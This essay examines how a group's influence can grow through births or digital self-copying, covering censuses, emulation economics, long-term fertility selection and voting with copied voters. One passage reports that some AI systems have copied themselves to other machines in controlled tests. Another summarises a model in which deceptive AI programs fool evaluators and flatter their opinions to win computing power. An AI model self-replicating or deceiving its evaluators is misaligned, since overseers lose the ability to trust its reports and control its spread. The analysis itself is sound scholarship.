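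Nigeria shows how open counting can fail. Its regions, and later its states, have received seats and federal money partly according to population, which gives each of them a reason to inflate its numbers. The first results of the 1962 census would have ended the North's majority, but officials later reported about 8 million more people there. The government abandoned that census, and southern politicians disputed its replacement a year later. The 2006 national census counted about 9 million people in Lagos state, slightly fewer than in Kano in the north. The Lagos government rejected this figure and published its own count of 17.5 million. Donald Horowitz, who studies ethnic conflict, observed that where people vote along ethnic lines, election results reflect the size of each group, and groups contest the census as they would an election.

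Inflating a count is easier and faster than raising children. A governor can report a million extra people this year, but a million extra babies won't be able to vote for 18 years. Competition over numbers is therefore more likely to distort the census than to raise the birth rate. Fixed shares remove much, but not all, of the reason to cheat. In Bosnia, which has fixed shares, activists urged Muslims to declare themselves Bosniaks in the 2013 census, and Republika Srpska rejected the results because it thought they included people who lived abroad.

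Fixed shares become harder to correct as they become less accurate. Vaishnav and Robaina estimate that a proportional allocation would give Bihar, Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan 48 more seats between them in 2029, and 82 more by 2051. Politicians who would lose those seats have a growing reason to resist the change, and they sit in the parliament that would have to approve it. Lebanon reduced the Christian share of its parliament from 55 percent to 50 percent only after a civil war.

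Belgium's constitution requires equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister, although Dutch speakers are a majority. It does not permanently fix each group's share of the lower house, where seats are reallocated between electoral districts every ten years according to population. Belgium stopped asking about language in its census after 1947 because the answers could change a town's official language.

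A fixed share could also have an expiry date, after which a new count would follow unless politicians agreed otherwise. India set such a date in 1976, and its parliament has now voted to postpone it a second time.

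## Digital minds that copy themselves

A community that tries to win elections through births has to wait about 18 years for each new voter. A digital mind could copy itself as soon as there was a computer to run the copy on. The copy would start with the original's memories, skills and opinions, so nobody would have to raise it, train it for a job or teach it what to believe.

Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, so people who write about copying have to reason from economics and biology. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared deciding whether to copy oneself to deciding whether to have a child. An upload would consider what the copy would cost, what sort of life it could afford and how much she wanted another person like herself around. The number of copies could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware, if someone paid for it.

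Almost all copies would hold the group's beliefs at first, but more could abandon them later as they had different experiences. Hanson suggested that a member of a family of a million copies might try especially hard to differ from the others, including in her values.

### From 1 percent to half in 13 years

In a hypothetical population of digital minds, each mind earns enough in a year, after running costs, to buy one new copy. One group, the copiers, spends half of this income on copies, so it grows by 50 percent a year. Another group, the savers, spends 5 percent and grows by 5 percent a year.

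| Year | Copiers | Savers | Copiers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 5 | 759 | 12,635 | 6% |
| 10 | 5,767 | 16,126 | 26% |
| 13 | 19,462 | 18,668 | 51% |
| 20 | 332,526 | 26,268 | 93% |

The ratio of copiers to savers rises by about 43 percent a year. If the ratio of a human group's members to non-members rose that much in each thirty-year generation, the group would take nearly four centuries to grow from 1 percent of the population to half.

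The copiers' share of the population would grow more slowly if some of them changed their minds. If a tenth of all copiers, including new copies, adopted the savers' outlook each year, the copiers would take 21 years to reach half the population and would never exceed two thirds.

A group of digital minds could prevent such losses by restoring members to a version saved before they had doubts, which human groups such as the Amish cannot do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes an organization that replaces each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, writes that whoever controls a virtual environment could program it to reset if certain things changed, such as which religion was dominant.

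### When wages fall

Growth of 50 percent a year can't last, because hardware takes materials and energy to build and run. If copies doubled in price, each mind would earn only half the price of a copy in a year, and the copiers would need 23 years to reach half the population. If each mind earned a tenth of the price in a year, they would need 105 years. Once wages covered only running costs, neither group could pay for new copies out of its earnings.

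Hanson explains why wages might fall that far. He imagines a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. She may agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its hardware and pay it back. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until another could barely make a living. Even if most lawyers refused, a few who accepted would be enough to lower wages for contract law to about the least that any of them would take, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of one woman.

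Hanson developed this scenario in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for "emulation". In a passage quoted on Econlib, he says that wages would fall to near the full cost of the hardware. He assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they haven't organized to avoid competing with one another.

After wages reached subsistence, a group could still gain share by being more productive, but not by wanting copies more. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year to run a mind, and every copier and saver earns that much. The savers then learn to work slightly faster and earn $10,200. If they bid up the price of computer time until running a mind costs $10,100, each saver still has $100 left over, while copiers without savings have to shut down. Shulman likewise expects that even a modest advantage in productivity could let one family of copies outbid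 the rest.

Hanson therefore thinks that minds who copy themselves just because they like having copies would become more numerous for a while but eventually be outcompeted. Minds that were too reluctant to copy would also be outcompeted. Over many rounds of copying, he expects selection to favour whichever spending brings the best long-term return, whether on copies, training, rest or anything else. It would also favour a relaxed attitude to death. A copy that earned too little to pay for its hardware would have to give it up, and the minds most willing to take that risk would be those who thought of such a death as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

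In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that competition among digital minds that copy themselves could eventually eliminate humour, play and even consciousness, if minds without them did the same work with fewer resources. He was concerned partly because this could happen without anyone choosing it, and he argued that preventing it might require global coordination.

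### Being useful to whoever pays

The copiers in the example multiply because they want copies and pay for them. A mind could also multiply because other people wanted its work, even if it didn't want copies of itself. Hanson expected investors to speed up selection by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because those people would be most likely to repay their loans.

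According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks the whole emulation economy might descend from a few hundred to a thousand people, with perhaps billions or trillions of copies of each. If employers chose one of these people because she was a brilliant engineer, and she happened to be a Quaker, then a tenth of all emulations would start out as Quakers once her copies made up a tenth of the population.

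In a critical 2016 Econlib review of the book, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the people paying would choose the most compliant and hard-working humans to copy. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) raises a similar worry that an unusually compliant mind could agree to more and more copies until they formed an enormous exploited underclass. Requiring each copy's consent would not protect them, because employers would have picked the original for its readiness to consent.

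Shulman thinks the market would favour emulations that accept deletion. Suppose an emulation does three times as much work in its best hour as in its average hour, counting sleep. An employer could save the emulation at its best, start a copy from that save for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. This would get three times as much work from each computer. Emulations that feared deletion would refuse to work this way. Shulman uses the term *superorganism*, which biologists apply to ant colonies, for a group of related emulations that accept deletion for the sake of shared aims.

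Whether someone accepts deletion may depend on their philosophical beliefs about survival. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, which a copy might provide. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third believed, or leaned towards believing, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. If Shulman is right about the market, nearly all emulations might eventually hold Parfit's view or something close to it because those who did would be cheaper to employ, so the view's popularity would not be evidence that it was correct.

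Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping copies' values the same is expensive, because copies get better at their jobs by adapting to them and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A company that keeps resetting its copies to one all-purpose version may lose to one that uses specialists. He also thinks contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values, since an emulation could agree before copying that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay its way. Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world. But his contracts would also favour minds that accept such terms, though he expects this selection to be weaker.

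Employers could also change the population's beliefs by deleting digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a company could delete an old digital mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. If the old edition held some moral view and the new one didn't, a majority view could almost disappear in a day without anyone changing their mind.

### Demand for today's AI systems

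In a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied his argument to intelligent software in general, not only to emulated brains. Developers and customers now decide how many *instances*, or running copies, of an AI system to start. When a bank moves its customer service from one system to another, it may stop thousands of instances of the old system and start thousands of the new one, probably without comparing their answers to moral questions. Some AI systems have copied themselves to other machines in controlled tests, but user demand still accounts for nearly all running instances.

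Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a later stage, in which AI programs design their own successors but humans still control the computers. The number of copies of program n in the next generation is:

next y_n = Σ_m Q_nm · f_m · y_m

Here y_m is the current number of copies of program m, and f_m is its fitness, the amount of computing power humans give its successors. Q_nm is the probability that a successor designed by m is program n. The sum is over every program m that might design n.

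Popular programs won't necessarily take over, because they may design poor successors. In Harris's model, average fitness can even fall towards zero. But it rises to the highest value that any line of programs can reach if he also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

Even then, the fittest programs may not be the best. Suppose an honest program does 8 units of useful work, while a deceptive one does 7 but fools its evaluators into crediting it with 9. The evaluators will give the deceptive program more computing power. Harris shows that if deception adds to fitness in this way, selection favours both usefulness and deception. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. That might work for programs that solve equations, but there is no agreed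 test of whether a program gives good moral advice. If evaluators rewarded advice they already agreed with, programs that flattered their opinions would multiply.

In Harris's model, programs don't communicate with each other and can't change how they design successors in response to what humans do. Real AI systems might do both, so the result shows how selection could favour deception, but not how strong the effect would be.

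### Ownership and limits on copying

If courts protect property, a group that copies slowly can lose most of its population share and still be rich. Suppose the copiers and savers both save whatever they don't spend on copies, and earn no interest. In year 13, when the two groups are about the same size, the savers have more than eight times as much money. If enough hardware were available at the old price, the savers could buy about 167,000 copies. They would then make up more than 80 percent of the population, even if the copiers also spent all their savings on copies.

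Hanson expected people who avoided copying to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". He also thought ordinary humans could gain from emulations, despite lower wages, if they owned shares in the companies that lent emulations money. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that under majority rule, digital minds that greatly outnumbered humans would be entitled to control the system of property rights.

Governments could instead limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that lets humans turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect that societies would soon restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or making parents set aside enough money for each child. If such rules would be fair for humans, similar rules could be fair for digital minds.

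A limit on copying would have to be strict to be effective. In a 2026 draft excerpted in *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers allowing each AI person to divide once a year. Their numbers could then double every year and rise about a thousandfold in a decade. This rule would not slow the copiers, since they make only one copy a year for every two members. If every mind, including each new copy, had to wait twenty years between copies, a group could at most double every twenty years. A group that started at 1 percent of the population would need about 133 years to match the size of the other 99 percent, if they made no copies and lost no members.

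Limits would also be hard to enforce. Hanson thought that if one country banned copying, emulations would eventually appear in another. Shulman suggests that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed unlimited copying could soon be powerful enough to dominate the others. Within a country, a government would need to know what was running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report only whether it had found a crime and then erase its memory of everything else. Shulman similarly imagines rival countries enforcing a treaty with joint teams of inspectors who are regularly reset to a saved state, so none could carry secrets home.

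Hanson thinks that some families of copies would also limit their own numbers, deciding centrally how many copies to make to keep the price of their work high. This would work for a family with a unique skill. But if another family could do the same work, it could make more copies and charge less.

### Whether a copy is another person

Copying increases a group's share of people only if the copies are separate people. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person called Shriya who duplicates herself. One Shriya works in a laboratory, while the other stays at home with their baby. He thinks the duplicate seems to deserve similar rights from the start, because otherwise a scientist who hated housework could create a miserable copy of herself to do it.

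If Shriya's duplicate died the day after being created, her death would seem less tragic than an ordinary human death, because the other Shriya would be almost exactly like her. If she died after years of separate life, the loss would be much greater. Schwitzgebel concludes that death may have to become a matter of degree if it is to keep its moral importance. If being a separate person is also a matter of degree, a census that counts only whole people can't record those degrees.

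Counting identical copies as one person would only briefly stop a group from increasing its share of the population by copying its members. The group could make each copy slightly different, and Schwitzgebel notes that this blurs the line between duplicating someone and creating someone new. Even identical copies would gradually become different people if they had different jobs and friends.

Whether copies are independent matters more when people treat the number who hold a view as evidence for it. Schwitzgebel describes an idea from Hanson in which someone who can't decide whether to marry asks a thousand duplicates of herself to think it over. If 900 of them agree, she has probably learned what she would have concluded after long thought, but much less about whether that conclusion is right, because all the duplicates started with the same blind spots. Karnofsky hopes that copies with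 different training and experiences could study philosophical questions and report back to the original. A group that kept resetting its copies to stop them from changing their minds would lose much of this benefit.

Digital minds could also run at different speeds. A mind running at a hundredth of normal speed might need only about a hundredth of the processing power. If so, a group could run 100 slow minds with the processing power of one at normal speed, though it would need more storage. The group would have 100 members instead of one, but together they would do no more thinking in a year than one mind at normal speed.

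## Whether shares would follow reproduction or reasons over centuries

Human families multiply far more slowly than digital minds could, but over a period of reflection lasting centuries, even slow growth could matter. A small group with large families, whose children keep its views, could in theory outgrow every group whose members hold their views because of arguments. Whether this happens depends partly on how quickly people change their minds and partly on whether birth rates and retention change over that time.

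### The case that reproduction wins

In addition to compound growth, a strict group's retention and birth rate could both rise over time because of who leaves. Suppose a strict church has 1,000 members and the 150 most open to outside ideas leave in each generation. The others marry each other and raise the next generation. If openness runs in families, through upbringing or genes, each generation contains fewer people whom an outsider could persuade. The same filter works on family size, because a woman who wants one child is more likely to leave a church that praises large families.

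In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Robin Hanson applies this reasoning to the worldwide fall in births. He doubts humanity will die out, because selection will probably favour people who have more children. He expects this mainly through insular subcultures, especially ones with their own rules about gender, marriage and childbearing. The Amish, Mormons and Orthodox Jews stay in close contact with the mainstream, and Hanson isn't sure they can keep growing while many of their young people leave. In another post, quoted in *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, he forecasts that population and the economy will shrink for several centuries and innovation will stop, until insular, fertile groups take over.

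Hanson's worry about young people leaving fits the Latter-day Saints better than the Amish or the Haredim, who keep about 85 percent of their children. For an insular group, size may be a greater difficulty than defection. At current growth rates, there would be about 130 million Amish in 180 years. The Amish usually leave school at about 14 and now rely on doctors from outside the community. A country with an Amish majority would have to train many more doctors and engineers from Amish families or manage with fewer, and the training would expose those students to outside ideas.

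The critic who quotes Hanson's forecast thinks it is obvious that such groups keep their families large by keeping women at home and poorly educated. If he is right, their growth depends on limiting what women know about other ways to live. According to a comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, Hanson has also suggested a group that would take most of its culture from the mainstream but add high fertility and some of the habits that help insular groups last. Such a group could spread modern values through births too, but the fastest-growing groups today are traditional.

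### When birth rates and retention evolve

*Religion, fertility and genes* (Rowthorn, 2011) models how selection could make a whole society more religious. Rowthorn assumes that religious people have more children for purely cultural reasons, and that people with a certain "religiosity" gene are more likely to become or remain religious. Religious families then pass the gene to many children, so it spreads even though it has no direct effect on family size. In the model, the gene eventually predominates even if many people leave religion, provided that the fertility gap lasts and religious people mostly marry each other.

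In a simplified model with one parent per child, religious people have 1.25 grown children per adult and secular people have 0.8.

| | People with the gene | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Children of religious parents who stay religious | 90% | 60% |
| Children of secular parents who become religious | 30% | 10% |
| Long-run religious share | 83% | 30% |

The ratio of people with the gene to people without it rises by about a quarter each generation. If people with the gene start as a tenth of the population, they reach half in about three centuries. Over the same period, without anyone finding a better argument for religion, the religious share of the population rises from 35 to 57 percent, and average retention among religious families rises from 67 to 82 percent.

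Nobody has found a single gene like this either, and any inherited inclination probably involves many genes with small effects. Such an inclination would not favour a particular creed. It might make someone a devout Catholic in one country or a devout Muslim in another, or draw them to a political movement whose members have few children.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, leave religion out and apply selection to family size itself. Suppose that three families have one, two and three children. The average family has two, but the average child grows up in a family with 2.33, because more children come from the largest one. If the tendency to have children is partly genetic, the next generation will have slightly more children than the last. In their model:

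change in fertility every five years = (h²/6) × (θ − f)

In this formula, f is the total fertility rate, θ is the number of children in the average child's family, and h² is heritability, the fraction of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. The 6 is the number of five-year steps in a generation. Collins and Page set h² at 0.3, the middle of the range in most modern estimates. They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts, which makes θ exactly one more than f. Fertility therefore rises by about 0.05 every five years, whatever its current level.

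Collins and Page apply this rule to countries that have already gone through the shift to small families. Their model projects 2.46 children per woman in Europe by the end of the century, compared with 1.83 in a model like the United Nations'. It projects a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, instead of 11.3 billion.

The rule can't hold throughout a long reflection, because over a thousand years it would add ten children per woman. It doesn't fit the recent past well either. Eurostat reports that fertility in the European Union fell from 1.57 children per woman in 2016 to 1.38 in 2023. A few years of decline don't disprove a slow upward pressure on fertility, but they show that other causes can easily outweigh it.

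Heritability also changes over time. Collins and Page cite research on Danish twins that found heritability close to zero before family sizes fell, and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. In France, the link between parents' and daughters' family sizes was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* Most earlier studies of other developed countries had found a stable or growing link.

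Collins and Page assume that no new way of life will appear that leads people to have fewer children. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, show how much this assumption matters. In their model, people inherit preferences from their parents but can copy lifestyles from others. According to Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 80 percent of people in the model begin with a latent preference for small families. Births stay high until someone sets an example, then fall quickly as others copy it. The people who still want large families gradually outnumber the rest, and births recover.

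In a second version of the model, new lifestyles keep appearing. Someone who resisted the last one may adopt the next, so low fertility can persist. Eric Kaufmann compared strict believers to insects resistant to DDT, but such insects may still be vulnerable to other pesticides.

A long reflection is supposed to keep producing new arguments, and these might persuade people who have resisted the old ones. A family whose members have ignored the case for atheism for two centuries may have no ready answer to a new argument from within their own faith. If a small group's ratio to everyone else rises by 20 percent a generation, that growth would be cancelled if 42 percent of its members left over a new idea every third generation. The ratio of Amish to other Americans rises about 3.5-fold a generation, so 71 percent of the Amish who now stay would have to leave in every generation to cancel their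 growth. New arguments could plausibly offset the modest fertility advantage of ordinary churchgoers, but they would have difficulty offsetting growth like that of the Amish.

### Two centuries of French secularization

In Collins and Page's model, fertility rises continually in developed countries. Arenberg and colleagues object that this has not happened over the past half century. They also compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly poorer countries. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two of these countries. In India, it fell in all 16 groups defined by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence.

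These declines are good evidence against endless population growth but weaker evidence about shares, since a group can become a majority of a shrinking population. But if every group ends up with equally small families, births will no longer favour any of them. A group can lose its fertility advantage without losing its members. Catholics in many countries once had larger families than Protestants, and the difference has since narrowed sharply. *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe* reports one explanation, that Catholics stopped following their church's teaching on contraception.

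In France, religion lost ground for two centuries even though religious families were larger. In *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, the economist Guillaume Blanc uses family trees that amateur genealogists posted online to date the fall in French births to before the Revolution, more than a century earlier than in other countries. Births fell first where the Catholic Church had lost influence. One sign of lost influence was a high share of local priests swearing loyalty to the Revolution's reorganization of the Church in 1791. Local poverty or farming conditions might have affected both religion and births, so Blanc also studied the children of migrants. Their family sizes still reflected how secular their parents' home region had been.

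The outlook that was spreading in France also led people to have fewer children. If devout and secular families had started out equally numerous, devout families had had 30 percent more children in every generation, and nobody had switched sides, the devout would have made up 86 percent of the population after seven generations, or about two centuries. Christians of any kind are now less than half of the French population. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and immigration has also changed France, but departures from religion have clearly outweighed large religious families there.

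The French case is less informative about the kind of group Hanson has in mind, because most French Catholics worked alongside secular neighbours, served in the same army and read many of the same newspapers. In models Colleran describes, this kind of contact decides whether a preference for small families spreads. It can spread even against strong natural selection if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to large families, but it doesn't spread if they learn mainly from their parents. Two centuries of secularization in France are therefore consistent with the growth of the Amish over the past century.

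### Whether people switch for good reasons

The French who left religion did not necessarily have better arguments than those who stayed. Colleran lists several ways small families can spread without anyone arguing for them. People imitate those with high status, who may have had few children because they spent years pursuing a career. A teacher influences a whole classroom and is herself an example of the life that education makes possible. People who move to a city see less of the relatives who might have urged them to have another child. Friendship and taxes have also drawn people into new religions. But cities and universities also expose people to new arguments, so moving to one can change someone's mind for good and bad reasons at once.

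If reasons had only a small effect, they might never prevail. Suppose people hold one of two moral views, and one view has better arguments. In each generation, 20 percent of each side switch for reasons unrelated to the arguments, such as marriage or a new job. Another 2 percent of those who hold the worse view switch because of the arguments. The better view would settle at only 52 percent of the population, because unrelated switching keeps returning people to the worse one. If just 1 percent of each side switched for unrelated reasons, the better view would reach 75 percent.

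The better view would have more success if people who switched for unrelated reasons copied a random acquaintance. Such copying favours neither side on average, so the small effect of the arguments would accumulate. Even then, the better view would take about 2,400 years to rise from half the population to 90 percent. People who held the worse view could prevent any rise by having about 4 percent more children.

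It is hard to measure how much switching follows reasons. The best evidence would come from people who gave up a view even though they lost friends or money by doing so, or from people with very different interests who heard the same arguments and moved in the same direction. Religious surveys seldom record enough about the arguments people heard to allow such comparisons.

### Conditions that decide the outcome

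| Condition | Births matter more if | Reasons have more chance if |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reflection | It lasts for many generations | It ends within a generation |
| Lifespan | People still have children young and die at today's ages | People live longer, have children later and keep an open mind |
| Freedom to leave | Leavers lose their family and livelihood | Leavers can find work and friends elsewhere |
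| Contact between groups | Children meet only members | Children meet people who disagree |
| Limits on reproduction | Each group can grow as it likes | No group can greatly outgrow the others |
| Decisions | They follow headcount at the end | They follow shares set at the start, or don't follow headcount |

Longer lives would slow growth through births if people also had children later. If a group's ratio to everyone else rises by half each generation, the ratio grows about 58-fold in 300 years if parents have children at around 30, but only 3.4-fold if they have them at around 100. But longer lives might also slow shifts in opinion. Some of these shifts happen because the young replace the old, and people who had settled their views before the reflection began could still hold them centuries later.

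Freedom to leave may conflict with a group's freedom to raise children in its own way. If the state required Amish children to attend high school, they would find it easier to leave, but their parents could fairly say that the state was trying to change their religion. If the state leaves the Amish alone, their growth is weak evidence of what their children would have chosen with more options.

### Would a long reflection have to be illiberal?

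Limits on reproduction would interfere with family life even more. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that markets and democracy, suitably updated, are the best way to govern even the far future. They call the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because it sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice.

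If a group with very large families threatened to dominate the reflection, the reflection's organizers might want to limit births, and someone would have to enforce the limit. China's one-child policy led to forced abortions and sterilizations. A limit aimed at fast-growing groups would also fall mainly on religious minorities. Goldstein and Salib have another reason to dislike such limits because they strongly favour futures with far more people living far richer lives.

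They also distrust predictions that simply extend a current trend. Karl Marx saw that early industry pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but he didn't foresee how markets and elected governments would respond. The prediction that insular groups will eventually become most of the population may be wrong for a similar reason. As the Haredi share of Israel's population grows, for example, other voters have more reason to cut the subsidies that help support large families.

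Defenders of a long reflection can reply that it need not restrict births. They want to postpone irreversible actions, such as dividing up the galaxies, and a family with ten children does nothing irreversible. They could let groups grow but limit how much influence they gain by growing. They could also protect people's freedom to leave a group, which is a liberal aim. Doing nothing would not be neutral, because it could give power to groups that would end free debate once they had a majority.

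Goldstein and Salib accept part of this reply. They say that liberal institutions may need radical changes and warn that AI voters could break the system because they can reproduce so easily. Their confidence that institutions will adapt is more convincing for human families than for digital minds. A government can watch a religious minority grow for decades before deciding whether to respond, but a group of digital minds that copied themselves could grow from 1 percent of the population to half in little more than a decade.

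## Whether equal votes remain fair when a group can multiply its members

AI voters could break democracy by reproducing, and the same danger applies to any decision made by counting people. Under *headcount weighting*, each person's values have equal weight, so a group's influence equals its share of the population, however it gained its members. This seems fair when nobody can choose how many supporters to have, but less fair if one member can create a thousand more.

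### Why a voter's origin might not matter

Democratic theorists have defended equal votes on several grounds, none of which depends on how a voter came to exist. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who disagree about justice still need common laws. He thinks majority voting respects them by giving each person's view the most weight it can have if all views count equally. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people often misjudge other people's interests and favour their own, so everyone needs an equal say and needs to be able to see that it is equal. Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None* (2014), thinks an equal say matters mainly because it prevents some people from becoming the inferiors of others.

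Suppose Ada, a digital copy of an accountant, has lived on her own for a year. She has opinions about a new tax, she will have to pay it, and other people may misjudge what she needs. If only the accountant can vote, Ada has to obey laws that her equal helped to make and she did not. All three arguments seem to support giving her a vote.

Bostrom and Shulman propose a "principle of ontogeny non-discrimination", where ontogeny means how a being came into existence. It holds that if two beings function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in their origin, they have the same moral status. A child conceived in a laboratory, for example, matters as much as any other child. Its main purpose is to stop digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste.

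However, Bostrom and Shulman don't think that equal status always requires equal treatment. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug may give it to a younger patient, who will benefit more, even though an older patient matters just as much. They suggest that a government might similarly limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, partly to reduce the incentive to make them.

### Votes made to order

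Suppose a town of 1,000 people rejects a new dam by 600 votes to 400. One supporter then buys enough computers to run 201 copies of herself, and the dam wins the next vote by 601 to 600, although nobody has changed their mind. If an opponent adds two copies, the supporter can add two more, so the result depends on who runs out of money first.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions to stop people from winning elections with "voting-clones". Bostrom and Shulman later wrote that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds. Much depends on how reliable that support is. If half of the copies turned against the cause, its supporter would gain nothing by making them.

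Kolodny's argument supports both sides. Ada would be an inferior without a vote. But if every mind gets an equal vote, people who can make minds gain more power than others, and a woman who can produce 201 votes has the kind of power over her neighbours that equal votes are meant to prevent.

Goldstein and Salib add that buying voters would destroy some of the benefits of democracy. A leader who needs millions of votes usually finds it cheaper to provide roads and schools for everyone than to pay each supporter. If one company can supply the votes, the leader has to please only that company. Democracy also helps prevent revolutions. A rich elite that fears a revolt can promise to share its wealth, but the poor have reason to expect the elite to break that promise once the danger passes. Giving the poor votes makes the promise credible, because future taxes then depend on what the middle voter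 wants. The promise would stop being credible if the rich could buy enough new voters to change who was in the middle.

### Three voters and three copies

Equal votes can also help people find the right answer. Suppose three people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 percent of the time. All three are right 21.6 percent of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). Their majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

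Three exact copies who see the same evidence give the same answer, so their majority is right only as often as any one of them, 60 percent of the time. If one of the 101 voters makes 100 copies of herself, she and her copies outvote the other 100 people, whose knowledge then no longer affects the result. The majority's accuracy falls from 98 percent to 60 percent.

Many human voters aren't fully independent either. Suppose three people all follow the same newspaper half the time and judge independently the other half, and the newspaper, like each of them, is right 60 percent of the time. Their majority is then right 62.4 percent of the time, halfway between the results for independent voters and for copies.

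The theorem doesn't show that a large, independent electorate would discover moral truths, because nobody knows whether people are right more than half the time on the hardest moral questions. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three independent voters is right 35.2 percent of the time, while three copies who vote identically are right 40 percent of the time. Goldstein and Salib expect this argument for democracy to weaken as technology makes individual predictions more accurate. If each voter were right 99 percent of the time, a majority of three would be right 99.97 percent of the time, which is only a small improvement. But more accurate predictions may not settle which goals are worth pursuing.

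Whether copies should count for less also depends on what voting is for. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher distinguishes two purposes. If voting is meant to collect diverse perspectives to find the truth, a thousand minds that reason identically add little. If it is meant to add up preferences, they count as a thousand, though he says a tyranny of the majority would still be a concern.

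A long reflection would need votes both to find correct answers and to settle competing claims. In a debate about whether insects can suffer, people vote to find the correct answer, so it matters whether they formed their views independently. When people who still disagree decide how to divide the galaxies, they also have to settle their competing claims, and a person's claim to a decent life is no weaker because someone could have predicted her opinions.

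### Clones on the ballot

Voting theorists have a criterion called *independence of clones*, but it concerns cloned candidates, not voters. Tideman (1987) proposed it in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* to deal with problems such as vote splitting. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them with no other candidate between them. Adding another clone should not change whether one of the clones wins.

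Suppose 60 of 100 townspeople prefer a swimming pool to a library and 40 prefer the library. If each person votes for one project, the pool wins. But if the council offers two nearly identical pools and the pool supporters split evenly between them, each pool gets 30 votes and the library wins with 40.

A points system can have the opposite fault. Suppose the council offers one pool and two libraries, and everyone thinks the second library is slightly worse than the first. Each voter gives two points to her first choice and one to her second. The pool gets 120 points from its 60 supporters. The better library wins with 140, including 60 from the pool's supporters, who all rank it second. It would have lost to the pool if nobody had proposed the second library.

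Tideman's own rule, *ranked pairs*, avoids both results. It compares the projects two at a time and builds a ranking from these comparisons, starting with the most decisive and leaving out any that would contradict earlier ones. The pool beats each library by 60 votes to 40, so it still wins. The original rule was independent of clones in nearly all cases, and Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, removed the exceptions by adding a way to break ties.

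Ranked pairs doesn't help when the voters multiply. Suppose 60 voters prefer a pool and 40 prefer a library. If one supporter of the library makes 21 copies of herself, the library wins by 61 votes to 60, under ranked pairs or any other majority rule. The same ballots might have come from 21 new residents, in which case the library ought to win.

Applying Tideman's criterion to voters, by counting identical rankings only once, would be much worse. The 60 people who prefer the pool would have one vote between them, and so would the 40 who prefer the library. To treat copies differently from new residents, officials would need to know where the voters came from, which ballots don't show.

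### Changing the weights or limiting the copies

Several remedies would reduce the gain from copying, but some would also affect ordinary families. Suppose 10 people in a population of 100 belong to one group. In the first case, each of the 10 makes 99 copies of herself. In the second, nobody makes copies, but the group has large families and grows to 30 people. The number of people outside the group stays at 90 in both cases.

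| Rule | Group's share of votes after copying | Group's share of votes after births |
|---|---|---|
| Every mind has one vote | 92% | 25% |
| Copies share the original's vote | 10% | 25% |
| Nobody may make more than one copy | 18% | 25% |
| All copies together have a fifth of the votes | 28% | 25% |
| Each group keeps its founding share | 10% | 10% |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. A woman with 99 copies would have a hundredth of a vote, and so would each copy. If 60 of the 100 supported a law and 40 opposed it, they would add 0.6 votes in favor and 0.4 against. People could still copy themselves, but they would not gain votes by doing so.

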